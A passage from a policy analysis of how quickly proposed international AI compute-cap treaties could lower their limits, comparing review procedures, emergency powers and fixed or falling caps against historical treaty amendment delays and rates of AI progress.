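*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti's 2023 draft, would have member states review the cap at a conference one year after the treaty takes effect, and at least once a year after that. The articles on review don't specify how the conference would decide or how soon a new cap would apply. The draft gives the job of adjusting the cap to an international agency, but only commits states to negotiate in good faith about creating one. If conferences were a year apart and their decisions took six months to take effect, the lag would be 18 months, as in the first example. States would also have to prepare and test emergency plans for stopping a training run or cutting off access to a model, which could help between conferences.

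MIRI's procedure can be much faster. The Director-General, who would head the technical body, could change the compute limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would last 30 days and then need the approval of the Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China. Either country could veto it.

Formal review conferences would take place only every three years. Scher and colleagues chose this interval because AI changes quickly, and compare it with the five-year reviews of the nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons treaties. They say it may need to be shorter. Three years of progress would use up 1.4 OOMs of the margin at 3× a year and three OOMs at 10×, so the margin would depend mainly on the technical body's power to make changes between conferences.

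Thirty days of progress is only 0.04 orders of magnitude at 3× a year and 0.15 at 60×. The greater risk is that the two governments disagree and the old cap returns on day 31. Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule as protection against pressure to loosen the limits. They also want a careful review to stop overzealous officials from imposing misguided restrictions. But the higher cap prevails under this rule whenever the evidence is disputed, and evidence of a new danger probably would be. An emergency cut could instead stay in force until both governments agreed to lift it. That would protect the margin better, though governments might refuse to give one official so much power.

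*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, includes the same 30-day emergency power but settles disagreements differently. Its council has 15 members and decides by majority if it can't reach consensus within 24 hours. Ten members make a quorum, so as few as six votes could keep a lower cap in force. This avoids deadlock between two governments, but the United States or China could lose a vote on its own AI industry, which may make either less willing to join.

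Inspectors then have to enforce the new cap. MIRI's draft gives countries 120 days after it takes effect to find and register all clusters larger than 16 H100s and move them into monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues say this 16-chip limit may have to fall, for instance to eight. If finding the newly covered clusters took another 120 days, progress would use up 0.16 OOM of the margin at 3× a year, 0.33 at 10× and 0.58 at 60×.

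The technical body can act more quickly on runs that inspectors already monitor. If monitoring reveals worrying abilities, the body can pause a run or a whole class of runs until it judges them safe. Pausing every run above 10²³ FLOP, for example, would have nearly the same effect as immediately lowering the cap tenfold.

### How existing laws and treaties have changed their limits

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold through a delegated act, which doesn't require a new law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by three more months. A change takes effect roughly three to six months after the Commission adopts it.

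LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of the AI Act's compute threshold among the year's priorities. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The threshold dates from 2023 and has gone more than two years without a change. If it had been a cap, its margin would have shrunk by over one order of magnitude in that time at 3× a year, and by over two at 10× a year.

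This is weak evidence about how fast governments would lower a cap, because the EU probably faces pressure to raise its threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counted about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. A threshold that triggers legal duties becomes more burdensome as more models cross it. The Commission might act faster if it faced an emergency.

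In the United States, two attempts to let officials revise a threshold had little effect. A 2023 executive order let the Secretary of Commerce update its threshold regularly, but President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. California's SB 1047 would have given a state agency a similar power, but the governor vetoed the bill.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how Congress could speed up American rulemaking by letting an agency put a rule into effect first and take public comments afterwards. For a cap, this would also give developers no time to rush through large runs before the limit fell. The article cites a study which found that American agencies were more likely to review their rules when the law set a clear interval.

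The table shows how long some changes to two older treaties took to come into force, and how much margin AI progress would have used up in that time. The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons.

| Change | Agreed | In force | Margin used up at 3× a year | At 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol: London Amendment | June 1990 | August 1992 | 1.0 OOM | 2.1 OOMs |
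| Montreal Protocol: Kigali Amendment | October 2016 | January 2019 | 1.1 OOMs | 2.2 OOMs |
| Montreal Protocol: faster phase-out of HCFCs, a group of refrigerants | September 2007 | May 2008 | 0.3 OOM | 0.6 OOM |
| Chemical Weapons Convention: listing of Novichok nerve agents | November 2019 | June 2020 | 0.3 OOM | 0.5 OOM |

The two amendments brought new chemicals under control and applied only to countries that ratified them, and ratification took over two years. The 2007 change was an "adjustment", which tightens limits on chemicals the protocol already covers. Adjustments bind every member six months after formal notification, without ratification. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a simpler procedure for technical changes than for amendments. Scher and colleagues cite it as a model, and their draft makes a similar distinction. Lowering a compute cap is closer to an adjustment,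 so requiring ratification each time would needlessly delay each reduction by a year or more.

These times start when governments agreed, so they leave out the delay between the danger appearing and the agreement. Attackers used a Novichok agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, 27 months before the listing took effect. The same lag would use up 1.1 OOMs of margin at 3× a year and 2.3 at 10×. Governments had less reason to hurry than they would with a cap, though, because the convention already banned using any toxic chemical as a weapon.

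### A fixed margin, fast revision or a falling cap

A treaty could set one low cap and leave it unchanged, rely on a technical body to revise the cap quickly, or lower the cap on a schedule written into the text. The table compares the starting margins these designs need. The fast technical body tests models every three months, decides within 30 days and enforces the new cap within another 120 days, for a total lag of about eight months. The schedule lowers the cap tenfold every year, and its margin has to last for two years.

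| Design | Margin at 3× a year | At 10× a year | At 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap, meant to last five years | 2.4 OOMs | 5.0 OOMs | 8.9 OOMs |
| Yearly review and six months to act | 0.7 OOM | 1.5 OOMs | 2.7 OOMs |
| Fast technical body | 0.3 OOM | 0.7 OOM | 1.2 OOMs |
| Cap that falls tenfold a year | none | none | 1.6 OOMs |

These numbers cover steady progress only. They leave out sudden jumps, counting errors and uncertainty about the danger point.

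A large fixed margin works even if nobody notices the danger. It needs no further votes, and developers know what the law will be in five years. It also suits a treaty whose members may stop cooperating. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has never been amended, and changes to an AI treaty might be just as hard to agree. But people bear the full burden of the low cap from the first day. MIRI describes the main goal as letting the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe, and a cap five orders of magnitude below the danger point forbids many models that would have been safe.

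**Fast revision** gives up much less. It lets governments respond to events, including new methods that nobody predicted, and raise the cap again if progress is slow or society develops better defences. But it depends on the tests working and governments acting on the results. With a margin of only 0.7 OOM, an invention as valuable as the Transformer, which Ho and colleagues estimate was worth 0.86 OOM, could make a run at the cap dangerous before the technical body had tested any model that used it.

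The technical body might act faster if the treaty specified a trigger that required no judgement about danger. For example, it could lower the cap whenever a legal run matched the best model from before the agreement, which is much easier to determine than whether a model could cause a catastrophe. MIRI mentions a similar aim of setting limits so low that nobody ever trains a more capable model than those that already exist. It says this might appeal to people who worry about job losses, for whom even small improvements matter. MIRI itself mainly wants to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous AI, and hopes that the danger point is above the level of existing models. Such a trigger would therefore forbid some models that MIRI would accept.

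**A falling cap** drops on a schedule unless governments agree to stop it, whereas under MIRI's consensus rule one government can block a lower cap. Nobody has to prove a new danger before the cap falls, and developers can still plan ahead. The Montreal Protocol used this approach in its original 1987 text, which required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, in steps by 1998. Governments then decided this was too slow, so in 1990 they agreed to end nearly all use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. A compute treaty could combine a schedule with quick revisions in the same way.

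A schedule for lowering the cap still relies on a guess about the rate of progress. If the cap falls tenfold a year while methods improve 60-fold, the margin shrinks by 0.78 orders of magnitude a year, but governments may still feel safe because the cap is coming down.

Kumar and Manning describe a threshold that adjusts without a forecast. It covers every model within an order of magnitude of the largest training run so far, and they expect it to capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year. The threshold rises as training runs grow, but it doesn't account for more efficient methods, and it wouldn't move if a cap kept the largest run at the same size.

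### The cost of lowering a cap too far

A schedule can also lower the cap too fast. Suppose a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP falls tenfold a year while methods improve only 3× a year. After two years the cap is 10²² FLOP, and a run of that size produces a model as capable as one trained with 9 × 10²² FLOP at the start. The best new legal models would get worse each year, and the cap would by then be 11 times lower than needed to keep the original margin. People could still use older models, but outside the exempt areas they would go without new ones that posed no additional danger.

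Governments can correct a cap that is too low more easily than one that is too high. They can raise a low cap and developers can train the models later, but nobody can be sure of recalling a dangerous model once people have copied it. This is a reason to make cuts quickly and review them afterwards. But after repeated false alarms, developers and governments may stop taking the cuts seriously. A cap that needs consensus to change could also stay too low for years if one government wanted to hold back another's industry.

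### How low a cap can go

A cap can fall only as far as it can be enforced. MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, if lowered tenfold a year, would reach MIRI's monitoring level of 10²² FLOP after two years. MIRI chose that level so that hobbyists and ordinary users wouldn't break the rules by accident. Scher and colleagues also say that models trained with that much compute have so far appeared harmless.

At that point the cap would equal the monitoring level, leaving no legal runs for inspectors to monitor. The technical body would lose its main source of new models to test, just as progress was making it possible for small runs to be dangerous. It could lower the monitoring level as well, but then hobbyists would have to report their projects.

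A commenter on MIRI's explanation of its thresholds thought 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough to build a superintelligence, but said a limit that low would be very impractical to enforce and that plans should avoid depending on it. One H100 could perform 10²⁰ operations in about 27 hours. According to MIRI, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. The table uses these two figures to show how long a home computer would need to reach the cap in each year of a tenfold schedule.

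| Years after the start | Cap | Time on a home computer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10²² FLOP | 11 months to 3 years |
| 3 | 10²¹ FLOP | 1 to 4 months |
| 4 | 10²⁰ FLOP | 3 to 11 days |

The limit might be slightly below 10²² FLOP, since few people would run a home computer for months to train one model. By the fourth year, though, governments would have to inspect private homes to enforce the cap.

If 10²² FLOP is the lowest cap that governments can enforce, the schedule can't protect anyone after the danger point falls to that level. If the danger point starts at a made-up 10²⁶ FLOP, this takes 8.4 years when it falls by a factor of 3 each year, four years at a factor of 10 and 2.2 years at a factor of 60. A fixed cap of 10²² FLOP would last exactly as long, but starting at 10²⁴ FLOP and lowering the cap later lets people train larger models in the early years. A treaty could last longer only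 by slowing the progress that lowers the danger point.
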